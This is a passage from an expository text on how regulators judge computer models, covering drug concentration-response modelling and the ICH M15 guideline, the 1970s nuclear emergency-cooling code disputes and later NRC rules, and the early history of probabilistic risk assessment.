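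Concentration-response modelling uses the same kind of measurements more efficiently. Every electrocardiogram is paired with a blood sample, and a statistician fits a line through all the pairs:

change in QT = a + b × concentration

The line gives the expected effect, with a confidence interval, at any concentration in the tested range. In their first human trials, companies already give small groups rising doses, often far above the eventual treatment dose, so those trials might supply all the data needed.

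Darpo, Benson and colleagues (2015), in *Results From the IQ‐CSRC Prospective Study Support Replacement of the Thorough QT Study*, tested the idea on six drugs whose effects were already known. Ondansetron, quinine, dolasetron, moxifloxacin and dofetilide lengthen the QT interval, and levocetirizine, an allergy drug, does not. The researchers gave each drug to nine of 20 healthy volunteers, at a lower dose one day and a higher dose the next. Six received a placebo. The researchers agreed the design and the pass criteria with the FDA beforehand. An effect counted as detected if the line relating drug concentration to QT change sloped upwards by a statistically significant amount and the upper end of the confidence interval for the predicted QT increase exceeded 10 milliseconds at the lower dose. For levocetirizine, the upper end had to stay below 10 milliseconds at the higher dose.

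The method classified all six correctly, but the sample was small. A method that misses 45% of drugs with the effect would still detect five out of five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the result does not rule out a miss rate that high at the 95% level. Other evidence made the result more convincing. FDA reviewers had by then examined nearly 400 thorough QT trials and knew that the effect almost always follows the concentration in the blood. Some of the study's researchers also simulated thousands of small studies using data from completed trials. With nine people on the drug, the simulated studies missed moxifloxacin's effect between 1% and 5% of the time and ketoconazole's weaker effect more than a quarter of the time.

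By January 2015, the FDA had begun to waive thorough QT trials on the basis of such data, according to *IQ QTc Working Group Completion* (2015), an announcement by the IQ Consortium, the industry group behind the study. The ICH revised its guideline that December to let concentration-response modelling of early trials replace the dedicated trial. Since early trials have no moxifloxacin group, developers must normally test concentrations at least twice the highest expected in patients. If they cannot reach that level, they can add evidence from cell and animal studies. The early trials must still include a placebo and good electrocardiograms.

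Thorough QT trials fell from 75% of the QT studies that the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while the share using the early-trial route rose from 6% to 39%, according to Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*. The sponsors of 38 thorough trials conducted from 2016 onwards had asked to use the early-trial route. The FDA refused 36 of these requests, most often because the concentrations tested were too low, and the sponsors in the other two cases ran the thorough trial anyway. The 38 cases leave out requests that the FDA granted and that never led to a thorough trial, so they do not give an overall refusal rate.

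Ji and two colleagues add that no drug has left the American market because of torsades since the FDA adopted the guidelines. Two of the three had also worked on the 2015 study. The lack of withdrawals is reassuring, but companies have also become better at discarding molecules that block the heart channel usually responsible, so it cannot all be credited to the modelling. The change was also modest, because developers still measure the drug's effect on human hearts and use the model only to get more information from those measurements.

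### Rating the model's role

After two decades of such cases, the ICH adopted a common scheme for judging models on 29 January 2026. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the European Union that July. The FDA issued the same text in June as FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), which is not legally binding. A developer fills in a table with six main elements:

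- **Question of interest:** the question that the modelling is meant to help answer, which can be broader than what the model itself calculates.
- **Context of use:** the model's role and scope in answering it, including the data behind the model and any other evidence.
- **Model influence:** the weight of the model's results in the decision, relative to the other evidence.
- **Consequence of a wrong decision:** the harm that could follow, taking into account how severe and how likely it is.
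- **Model risk:** the model's contribution to a possible wrong decision and its effects, which combines influence and consequence.
- **Model impact:** how far the approach departs from what regulators normally expect.

The developer rates the last four as low, medium or high and justifies each rating. A model that is the only evidence generally has high influence. Model risk is high if influence and consequence are both high, and low if both are low. A model with higher risk needs more checking.

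Consider an imaginary blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding if its concentration rises too far. A common antifungal blocks the enzyme that removes it. In one version of the case, the company has only a simulation of the two drugs together. In the other, it has run a trial with single doses and uses the model to check that the result holds for daily treatment. Reasonable ratings might be:

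| Element | Simulation alone | Simulation supporting a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | What dose is safe with the antifungal? | What dose is safe with the antifungal? |
| Context of use | Predict the whole interaction | Extend the trial result to daily doses |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |
| Model impact | High | Low |

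The trial reduces the model's influence, but a wrong dose would still make patients bleed, so the consequence rating remains high. The "medium" rating for model risk is a judgement. When the influence and consequence ratings differ, the guideline allows the more important one to determine the risk, so a cautious reviewer could defend "high".

EMA's decisions followed a similar pattern before the guideline existed. Yu, Ursino and colleagues (2026), in *Usage and regulatory acceptance of PBPK models in paediatric drug applications*, rated 25 paediatric cases from 2015 to 2024 by the M15 definitions. EMA had accepted six of the eight low-influence models, five of the nine medium-influence models and three of the eight high-influence models. The numbers are small, and the researchers assigned the ratings afterwards from public documents. The most common reason for rejection was a lack of data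 to evaluate the model.

EMA credits some of the concepts in M15 to ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computational models of medical devices, such as one that calculates whether a heart valve's frame will crack. V&V 40 bases the amount of checking a model needs on model risk, which combines the model's influence and the consequence of the decision. M15 keeps that structure and adds model impact, which alerts the regulator to an unusual request but does not determine how much checking the model needs. The FDA has also used the idea of model risk in draft guidance on AI.

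### When the company proposes the ratings

A weakness of the scheme is that the developer proposes the ratings, and it has less validation to do if it rates its model's influence as low. The developer also fills in the last line of the table, on whether the model's results count as evidence. EMA notes that "assessment" there does not mean the regulator's own review.

The guideline's main remedy is for developers and regulators to agree early. It encourages developers to show regulators the table while they are still planning, so that a regulator can dispute a rating before anyone has built a case on it. Developers should also write down the technical criteria that the model must meet, preferably in an analysis plan completed before they see the data or run the analysis. They need to justify any later changes in the final report.

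Fixing the criteria in advance matters because the choice of criterion can decide whether a model passes. The diclofenac model overestimated exposure in the blood by about 75%, which passes a twofold limit but fails a 1.25-fold limit. A developer that has already seen this result has an incentive to argue for the twofold limit. But M15 sets no numerical limits and only recommends the analysis plan. A plan also offers less protection when the developer already knows the results of the trials used to build its model.

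Uncertainty reporting is another weak point. At the EMA workshop, a research consortium reported that 65% of the agency's procedures involving such models had covered uncertainty only briefly, and that the methods were adequate in fewer than half of those.

M15 also expects developers to submit their data and code or keep them available for inspection. This kind of access mattered more than any rating in the diclofenac case, because FDA staff ran the model themselves, found which assumptions controlled its predictions for the tissues under the skin, and changed those assumptions. The company had consulted the agency before applying, but the model it submitted still had those faults.

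## Computer codes for emergency reactor cooling

The accident that dominated American nuclear licensing around 1970 was the sudden loss of a reactor's cooling water. Reactor manufacturers have no full-scale test of this accident to fall back on, whereas a company whose drug-exposure model fails a review can still run the clinical trial. The case for safety therefore rests on computer programs, which nuclear engineers call codes, and on experiments with smaller equipment.

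### What happens when a main pipe breaks

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, pumps drive water through a core of fuel rods at about 300°C, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. Each rod is a zirconium-alloy tube about a centimetre wide, filled with uranium oxide pellets. The tube, or cladding, keeps radioactive fission products out of the water. A loss-of-coolant accident is any break that drains the system faster than the normal supply can refill it. Designers must consider breaks up to the complete severance of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

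Leeper ran Aerojet Nuclear, a company that carried out cooling experiments in Idaho for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. His *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?* (1973) describes what happens when the pipe breaks. The pressure collapses, and the water turns to steam and rushes out, a phase engineers call blowdown. The chain reaction stops by itself, because it needs liquid water to slow the neutrons. But radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 5% of full power, or 150 megawatts in a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts. The fuel rods now have mostly steam around them.

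As the pressure falls, tanks of pressurised water empty into the pipes that feed the reactor. Water that reaches the vessel has to fall through the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core, then fill the bottom of the vessel and rise among the hot rods. Pumps then take over the cooling. Leeper's graph of the critical period covers 30 seconds.

The temperature T of a short length of rod follows from a heat balance:

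C · dT/dt = D + R − h · A · (T − Tc)

C is the heat needed to warm this length by one degree, D is the heat from radioactive decay, A is the surface area and Tc is the temperature of the coolant. R is the heat released when hot zirconium reacts with steam. R rises so steeply with temperature that the reaction can heat very hot cladding faster than steam can cool it. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle. If cold water then shatters the cladding, the fuel can collapse into a heap that water cannot penetrate, and the heap can melt.

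The hardest term to calculate is h, which measures how readily heat passes from the rod to the coolant. It drops sharply when steam replaces water, and it depends on bubbles and droplets that no code could track individually, so modellers fit it to experiments. A code divides the whole reactor into blocks, balances mass, momentum and energy in each, and advances in small time steps.

Leeper called a full-scale blowdown "impractical", which understates the difficulty. Even a successful test would put a power plant out of service, and a failed one could melt the core. By 1967 the AEC's advisers had concluded that molten fuel might break through the containment building, until then the last barrier protecting the public. That left the emergency cooling system as the last reliable defence, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that it worked.

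### The Semiscale tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a small rig called Semiscale. They heated an imitation core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water never reached the core, because steam rising from the vessel held it back and it left through the same break. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the NRC, reports that the result surprised the researchers. The methods then used to analyze emergency cooling had not predicted it.

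The AEC replied, with good reason, that Semiscale did not represent a reactor. The imitation core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor. The rig had only one cooling loop, and that loop was the broken one. A power reactor has two to four loops, so it can receive emergency water through the intact ones. A small vessel also has more hot metal wall for each litre of water, so the wall boils off a larger share of the water.

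The rig was a fair test of the codes even if it was a poor copy of a reactor, because their equations were supposed to hold for any vessel whose dimensions an engineer entered, including a small one with one loop. Their predictions had failed on the rig. One of the scientists involved told a reporter that the researchers felt fairly sure they could flood a real core but "can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

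Fuel rod experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee revealed further problems. Cladding became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,371°C), and after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F (1,066°C), although manufacturers held that it would survive below 2,700°F (1,482°C). The rods could also swell by more than 100%, compared with the 60% indicated by industry tests, and swollen rods can block the channels the cooling water flows through.

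The AEC tried to keep the Semiscale results quiet. At first it did not tell even the congressional committee that oversaw it, and the *Washington Post* broke the story in May 1971. By then the researchers had dismantled the rig to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. In June the AEC issued interim criteria without waiting for new experiments or for its task force to finish. Calculations of an accident had to show that the cladding stayed below 2,300°F (1,260°C) and that no more than 1% of it reacted with water or steam. Manufacturers had to assume that all the emergency water injected during blowdown, a quarter to a third of the total, went straight out of the break.

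That assumption let the AEC avoid deciding whether Semiscale resembled a reactor. If the rig was misleading, the calculation would only be too pessimistic. The effect on the industry was modest. Two reactors in Florida were expected to lose 7 or 8% of their peak power, and two others about 2%. Walker judges that the AEC acted so fast mainly for political reasons, since more than fifty plant applications were waiting and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays.

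### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The dispute over emergency cooling continued after the interim criteria were issued. In a July 1971 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in war, called emergency cooling systems "likely to fail" and demanded a halt to new operating licences. In late November the AEC ordered a national hearing on the criteria, and the hearing's outcome would apply to all licensing cases. In December a licensing board announced that it knew too little about emergency cooling to license Indian Point II, a plant near New York City.

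The hearing began in early 1972. According to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, a short history of the dispute, it took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript exceeded 22,000 pages. The AEC let participants question one another's witnesses, which was unusual for a hearing on a general rule. A coalition called the Consolidated National Intervenors, which relied on the Union of Concerned Scientists for its technical case, spent more than 50 of the first 122 days asking questions.

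The AEC's regulatory staff argued that the codes did not have to be accurate as long as their errors fell on the safe side. The staff had assumed the worst pipe break, no benefit from water injected during blowdown, and every rod as hot as the hottest. *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had given this position qualified support. The committee found some provisions "clearly conservative" and others possibly not, but considered the criteria as a whole conservative enough for interim use. It also wanted more experiments and better cooling systems, including designs that would prevent steam from blocking the water.

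Manufacturers had maintained for years that their designs had ample margins and that much of the AEC's safety research dealt with accidents too unlikely to matter. They had a commercial reason to resist more pessimistic assumptions, because lowering the permitted temperature restricts the power at which a plant can run. Leeper, whose company worked for the AEC, also objected to excessive conservatism. Three manufacturers offered new data with or after their closing arguments, but the staff declined to use the data because they were not in the hearing record and were too incomplete to evaluate properly.

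Some of the most damaging testimony came from the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) own side. Members of its task force had argued that the codes were ambiguous, unproven and unreliable on important points, and that only experiments could show whether they applied. The head of nuclear safety at Oak Ridge had reported his staff's concern that a 2,300°F limit would not always prevent embrittlement. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) acknowledges that two staff members largely disagreed with the original staff position, and that several witnesses from Oak Ridge and Aerojet had at first disputed parts of it. The AEC released internal memoranda and early drafts that clearly showed these disagreements.

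The Union of Concerned Scientists called the codes "highly inadequate" and attacked one of their assumptions. The calculations assumed that the rods would roughly keep their shape, so that water could flow between them, even though the calculations were supposed to establish, among other things, whether the rods would do so.

Much of the dispute was about whether pessimistic assumptions about known quantities can make up for ignorance of others. They can when engineers know roughly how large the unknown effect might be. For example, assuming extra decay heat can cover a moderate error in the heat transfer coefficient, h. It cannot be relied on to cover a process missing from the code, and the Semiscale tests had just shown that the codes had missed one. The critics were right about this, but it did not mean that the cooling systems would fail. According to the AEC, none of the experts the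 critics relied on supported shutting the plants down.

The hearing did not cover what might cause a pipe to break or how likely a break was. The staff defended the exclusion by arguing that the rule assumed the accident and addressed only whether the cooling system would control it.

### Prescribed pessimism

The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973. Section 50.46 of its regulations sets the limits that a calculated accident must meet. The cladding must stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C), which is 100°F below the old limit, and no more than 17% of its thickness may oxidise at any point. The oxidation limit fixed a gap left by the old temperature limit, which would have allowed cladding to stay at 1,950°F for 35 minutes even though Oak Ridge had shown that this would make it brittle. The rule also limits the hydrogen produced and requires that the core keep a shape that water can cool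 and that cooling continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

Appendix K to the same regulations prescribes how to do the calculation. Among other things, the analyst must assume that:

- the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power;
- decay heat is 20% above the industry's standard estimate of the time;
- emergency water injected while steam is still sweeping it out of the break is lost;
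- cladding that has dried out during blowdown does not become wet again until blowdown ends;
- the most harmful single failure in the emergency equipment happens as well.

Together, the assumptions about power and decay heat raise the calculated decay heat by about 22%, since 1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224. Manufacturers also had to calculate the swelling and bursting of the cladding explicitly, and to show that their results did not depend on how finely they had divided the reactor into blocks.

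This arrangement made the codes easier to defend, because a reviewer could check that a manufacturer had followed the prescribed method without first deciding how a real accident would unfold. But the method described an accident that would never happen in quite that form, which made the codes less informative and the method a poor guide for designing a better cooling system. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already made this criticism of the interim version.

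Meanwhile the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and other petitioners had asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. They argued that a plant could meet the interim criteria without having the "abundant emergency core cooling" that the AEC's general design criteria required. The AEC answered that the law required only "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe, not a guarantee of zero risk. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1975. Judge Robinson (1975), in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, noted that the Supreme Court had accepted the same reading of the law in 1961, and found that most expert witnesses supported the criteria for interim use.

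The court considered only whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily. It did not decide whether the codes were right or set a numerical standard for "reasonable assurance". The petitioners had taken no part in the hearing on the rule, and they sought drastic relief before the hearing had finished. The judgment established that a regulator may lawfully accept a calculation that experts dispute if it has considered the dispute and given its reasons.

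### The LOFT reactor

The experiment the critics wanted had been in preparation since 1963. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho was a real reactor, built so that researchers could drain its cooling water. Its power was 50 megawatts, a sixtieth of a commercial plant's, and its water volumes and flow areas were scaled to match. Poor management, a change of purpose and the AEC's preference for spending on a new type of reactor delayed it. The first test with nuclear fuel was in December 1978, five years after the rule it was supposed to inform.

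In that test the cladding peaked at about 516°C (960°F). In the next, at higher power in May 1979, it reached about 641°C (1,185°F). Both peaks were far below the 1,204°C limit, mainly because water surged back through the core during blowdown and wetted the rods within seconds, before the emergency water could arrive. Calculations made before the first test had missed this effect and so predicted fuel temperatures that were too high. A licensing calculation would also have overestimated them, because Appendix K forbids counting the cooling from such rewetting.

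The codes had been wrong again, this time on the safe side. Some engineers suspected that the thermocouples welded to the outside of the rods had helped cool them by drawing heat away and encouraging rewetting. The LOFT core was also less than half as tall as a commercial one, and neither test was at full power, so engineers could not apply the results directly to a large plant. They used them mainly to find and correct errors in the codes. By the end of 1982 they could compare the codes with 43 tests, covering small breaks and power failures as well as large breaks.

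Leeper had described the logic of this work in 1973. Researchers would check the codes against tests on apparatus of several sizes, from a clear plastic model with air in place of steam up to LOFT, and against minor disturbances at working power plants. They would then use the pattern of errors across the sizes to estimate the error at full size. That estimate is an extrapolation, but if a code performs equally well at several scales, there is some reason to trust it at the next.

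Engineers eventually answered the question Semiscale had raised with full-size tests instead of extrapolation. In the 1980s a facility in Mannheim, Germany, reproduced a reactor vessel and its downcomer at full size, with injected steam in place of nuclear fuel. Emergency water fell on the side of the downcomer away from the break while steam rose on the side near it. The two streams have little room to separate in a narrow rig, so small-scale tests had produced more bypass than a full-size reactor would. The AEC's objection to Semiscale had been correct, though nobody could have known that in 1971.

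### Realistic codes and the rule of 59

In 1988 the NRC used this research to change section 50.46. Applicants may still follow Appendix K, or they may use a realistic code if they estimate its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. NRC guidance accepts a probability of 95%. Engineers call the second method best estimate plus uncertainty. It appeals to utilities because a less pessimistic calculation can justify running the same reactor at higher power.

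Analysts begin by listing the quantities they are unsure of, such as the decay heat, the flow through the break and the heat transfer coefficients. They give each one a range and a probability distribution based on experiments. The computer then draws a random value for each quantity from its distribution, simulates the accident and records the peak cladding temperature. Analysts repeat this with new random values, and they need to know how many runs are enough.

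Let T95 be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows its value, but each random run has by definition a 0.95 chance of falling below it. The highest of n runs is a safe upper estimate of T95 unless every one of them falls below it, and the chance of that is

0.95ⁿ

To have 95% confidence in the estimate, the analyst needs this chance to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

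The chance of underestimating T95 is 0.0510 with 58 runs and 0.0485 with 59, so 59 runs are enough for 95% confidence. If the hottest of the 59 reaches 1,050°C, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would stay at or below that temperature. Engineers call this a 95/95 bound. It is another form of the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, which gives 60 runs when p is 5%.

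The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying result in 1941. It does not depend on the shape of the distribution, and 59 runs are enough however many quantities the analyst varies. An analyst who wants a less erratic estimate can run the code 93 times and take the second-highest temperature. A joint bound on three results, such as temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, takes 124 runs.

The trials in this case are runs of a code, however, not accidents in a reactor, so any process the code leaves out is missing from all 59 runs. An analyst in 1970 could have made 59 runs, or 59,000, with a code that ignored steam bypass and obtained a tight but worthless bound. The same is true if the assumed distributions are wrong. If the range for h is too narrow, the calculated temperatures will agree closely with one another, and the formula does not check for this error.

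The bound also allows up to 5% of possible runs to be hotter, and does not limit how much hotter. It assumes that the accident has happened, so it covers neither the chance of a break nor what people might do afterwards. The calculation for a severed pipe, even after three decades of refinement, would not have predicted the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open there and coolant drained away slowly. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow and much of the core melted.

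An analyst can also abuse the method by repeating it. A single set of 59 runs has about a 5% chance of giving too low a figure. Running five sets and reporting the lowest maximum raises that chance to 22% (1 − 0.9515⁵). As with drug models, the remedy is to fix the plan before seeing the results, including the number of runs and the starting point of the random-number generator.

### The present law

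Section 50.43(e) of the NRC's regulations now sets the evidence required for reactor designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that rely on new means of safety such as cooling by natural circulation. The applicant can demonstrate each safety feature, and the way the features affect one another, by analysis, tests, experience or a mixture of these, provided enough data exist to assess the analytical tools over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and accidents. Alternatively, the applicant can test a prototype plant over such a range. The prototype must match the planned design in all features and size, but the NRC can require extra protection around it during the tests.

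The rule requires measurements whether the applicant relies on a test or a calculation, and it does not rank one above the other. The applicant can choose to make the measurements on the whole plant or on the parts of it that the codes have to describe. In practice, testing the parts is much cheaper, because experimenters can use electrically heated rigs like Semiscale's successors.

Part 53, the optional framework that the NRC published in March 2026, applies the same idea to reactors of any type. In eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, *§ 53.440 Design requirements* (2026) lets applicants combine calculations with tests and experience. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* (2026) requires codes to be qualified for their conditions of use, including codes for heat and flow, reactor physics, fuel behaviour and radioactive release. A code checked only against small leaks,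 for example, would not qualify for a severed pipe. For the most serious accidents used to set the design, the section still requires a conservative analysis that credits only safety-grade equipment and the required actions of operators. The newest rules therefore keep some of the conservatism prescribed in 1973, but not the detailed instructions for applying it.

On 2 April 2026 the NRC proposed a rule to let applicants draw on other government bodies' earlier authorisation and testing of reactors. In May 2025 President Trump had ordered the NRC to create this option for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) had tested and found to work safely. His order said that the NRC should consider only risks arising from the new commercial use, and not revisit those the departments had dealt with. The NRC received 136 sets of comments and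 finalised the rule on 22 October, and it was due to take effect in late November.

The final text gives the NRC more discretion than the order suggests. The NRC added section 50.43(f), which lets an applicant cite an earlier authorisation to show that a design meets 50.43(e), and made a matching change to section 53.440. The applicant must explain how the authorisation satisfies each requirement. The applicant must also identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement.

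A demonstration reactor can provide very good evidence about the conditions it has been through, but a year of steady operation reveals little about how it would respond to a broken pipe. The rule lets applicants cite the departments' analyses as well as their test data. A commercial application could therefore include an accident calculation that nobody has compared with an accident test, endorsed by a department that also promotes nuclear power. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 partly because it had combined promotion with regulation. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports criticism that the president's orders, which also set an 18-month limit for approving new designs, have reduced the NRC's independence. How much the new route weakens the evidence will depend on whether NRC reviewers have the time and freedom to reject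 citations that do not apply.

Another proposal concerns changes to the codes. A utility now needs the NRC's review to change certain calculation methods in its safety analysis. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let utilities make such changes without that review if they adopt an acceptable programme for verification, validation and estimating uncertainty. The NRC would judge the programme instead of each change, much as European drug regulators judged the Simcyp software once for many later uses. Those regulators limited their approval to one version of the software and a few kinds of prediction, whereas the NRC's proposal is meant for methods that will keep changing.

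## Probabilistic risk assessment in reactor licensing

The cooling codes start from a broken pipe and calculate what follows. They don't show how often a pipe breaks, how often the pumps then fail, or whether a different accident is more likely. Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to try to answer these questions. They list the ways an accident could happen, estimate the frequency of each from the failure rates of equipment and people, and add up the results. The method suits accidents too rare to count, because engineers can learn how often pumps fail without ever seeing a meltdown. But the total leaves out any accident the analysts didn't think of, and no test can show that their list is complete.

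### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree works forwards from an initial failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full PRA of nuclear power plants, illustrates this with a break in a large pipe. The analyst lists the systems that affect what happens next: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment building. The tree splits at each system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Four systems give 2⁴ = 16 paths. Some are impossible because the other systems cannot run without electricity, and removing these cuts the number by about half. The frequency of each remaining path is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each success or failure on that path.

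A fault tree traces a system's failure back to its causes. Emergency equipment needs alternating current for power and direct current for its controls. Losing either stops the equipment, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. If each is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current is lost only if the grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of those failures. The analyst extends the tree downwards until it reaches failures for which records exist.

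Multiplying is only safe if the failures are independent. Suppose that a plant has two safety pumps, either of which can cool the core, and that each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 demands:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for each pump's separate failures:

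0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

Both pumps now fail together about once in 900 demands, eleven times as often as in the first calculation. When one cause disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Adding a third pump of the same type hardly helps. If the pumps failed independently, a third would reduce the risk of losing them all to one in a million, but if the shared cause disables all three, the risk stays at about one in 1,000.

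The two trees fit together. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts when either the power or both pumps fail, the frequency of a melt from this cause is

0.001 × (0.002 + 0.00108) ≈ 0.000003

or about once in 325,000 reactor-years. A full PRA adds up thousands of such sequences. Their sum is the core damage frequency.

### Early estimates

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a study of the worst reactor accident its experts could imagine, which it estimated would kill 3,400 people. The study polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, though some of them refused to give a number. A 1965 update estimated even worse consequences because reactors were larger by then, so the AEC looked for probabilities that would put the result in context.

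*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates of the likelihood of a major reactor accident that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) received while updating an earlier accident study. One contractor, working from very limited operating data, concluded that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years. That figure probably reflected the shortage of experience as much as the danger of reactors. The other estimate, based on judgement, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from one in 10⁸ reactor-years to one in 10¹⁶. For scale, 10¹⁶ years is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the updated study.

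A similar dispute arose over emergency shutdown. About once a year, a typical plant has a disturbance that requires the control rods to stop the chain reaction. In 1969 the consultant E. P. Epler estimated that the rods would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, or about once a year across 1,000 reactors. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, put the probability at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion.

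Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards easily produces such numbers. If five independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, all five would fail together once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But one shared defect can defeat all of them, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so even their lowest estimate was 40 billion times the company's.

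### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a much larger study. AEC leaders hoped that low probabilities would reassure a public alarmed by the 1957 study and by the hearings on emergency cooling. Rasmussen warned them to expect "a significant lack of precision". In May 1973, before he had done much work on fault trees, he gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for the probability of a core melt with serious health consequences.

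The study took three years, about sixty people and four million dollars. Rasmussen's team analysed one plant of each main American type, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors that the AEC expected by about 1980. Reactors had not run long enough to provide most of the failure rates, so the team took many from coal-fired power stations and chemical plants. The ranges for these rates typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000. The team sampled at random from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty of each system's failure probability. It also searched for common causes that could produce several failures, including shared hardware and repeated maintenance errors.

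The final report, which the newly created NRC published in October 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, much higher than the one in a million that officials had been used to. They were also surprised that small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the severed main pipe that had dominated the hearings.

But the team found that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. It estimated that an accident would kill 1,000 or more people within about a year only once in 100 million reactor-years. The executive summary compared this risk, for 100 reactors, with the chance that a meteorite would kill as many Americans. It also compared reactor accidents with air crashes, fires and dam failures. Wellock traces these comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations.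 The comparisons were misleading because the frequency of air crashes came from records, while the frequency of reactor accidents came from a new and untested calculation. The notes to the charts gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as only a factor of five in either direction.

### The Lewis review

Complaints from Morris Udall, who chaired a congressional committee, led the NRC to appoint seven outside reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely where the data were adequate. They considered the study the most complete picture yet of accident probabilities and a great improvement on earlier attempts.

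The reviewers were much harsher about how Rasmussen's team had applied the method. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the team had understated its uncertainty. The data were often too sparse, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them, and the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of its draft. The reviewers also called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report".

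A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 shows why the reviewers could not tell whether the study's estimate of total risk was too high or too low. The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. A single cause had damaged many protections at once, and the reviewers did not accept the study's conclusion that fires contributed negligibly to the risk. But the operators made emergency repairs and shut the reactors down safely, and the study did not account for such improvisation.

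The reviewers accepted that no tree can include every possible accident, and thought it enough for analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that the accidents they left out contributed little to the risk. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below the limit set by experience. Littlewood and Strigini later made a similar argument about software, that confidence beyond what the operating record supports has to come from trust in the analysis.

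Lewis and colleagues also criticised the NRC because its research and regulatory priorities still did not adequately reflect the study's most useful result, which was the importance of small leaks and human error.

### The partial withdrawal of January 1979

On 18 January 1979 Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the agency's response. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It continued to support PRA and told its staff where they could use it:

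- They could rank accident sequences by importance and compare alternative designs, if they took account of the reviewers' criticisms.
- They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- They could not estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data, and had to quantify the uncertainty or make a conservative analysis.
- They could not base a licensing decision about a particular site on the study's model of deaths and damage until others had refined and tested it.

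The NRC had, in effect, narrowed the study's context of use. This was reasonable because an error about a valve that two designs share may largely cancel out when the designs are compared, as errors in skin permeability did for the two diclofenac gels. But the error would not cancel out if the study had omitted a common cause of failure that affects only one of the designs.

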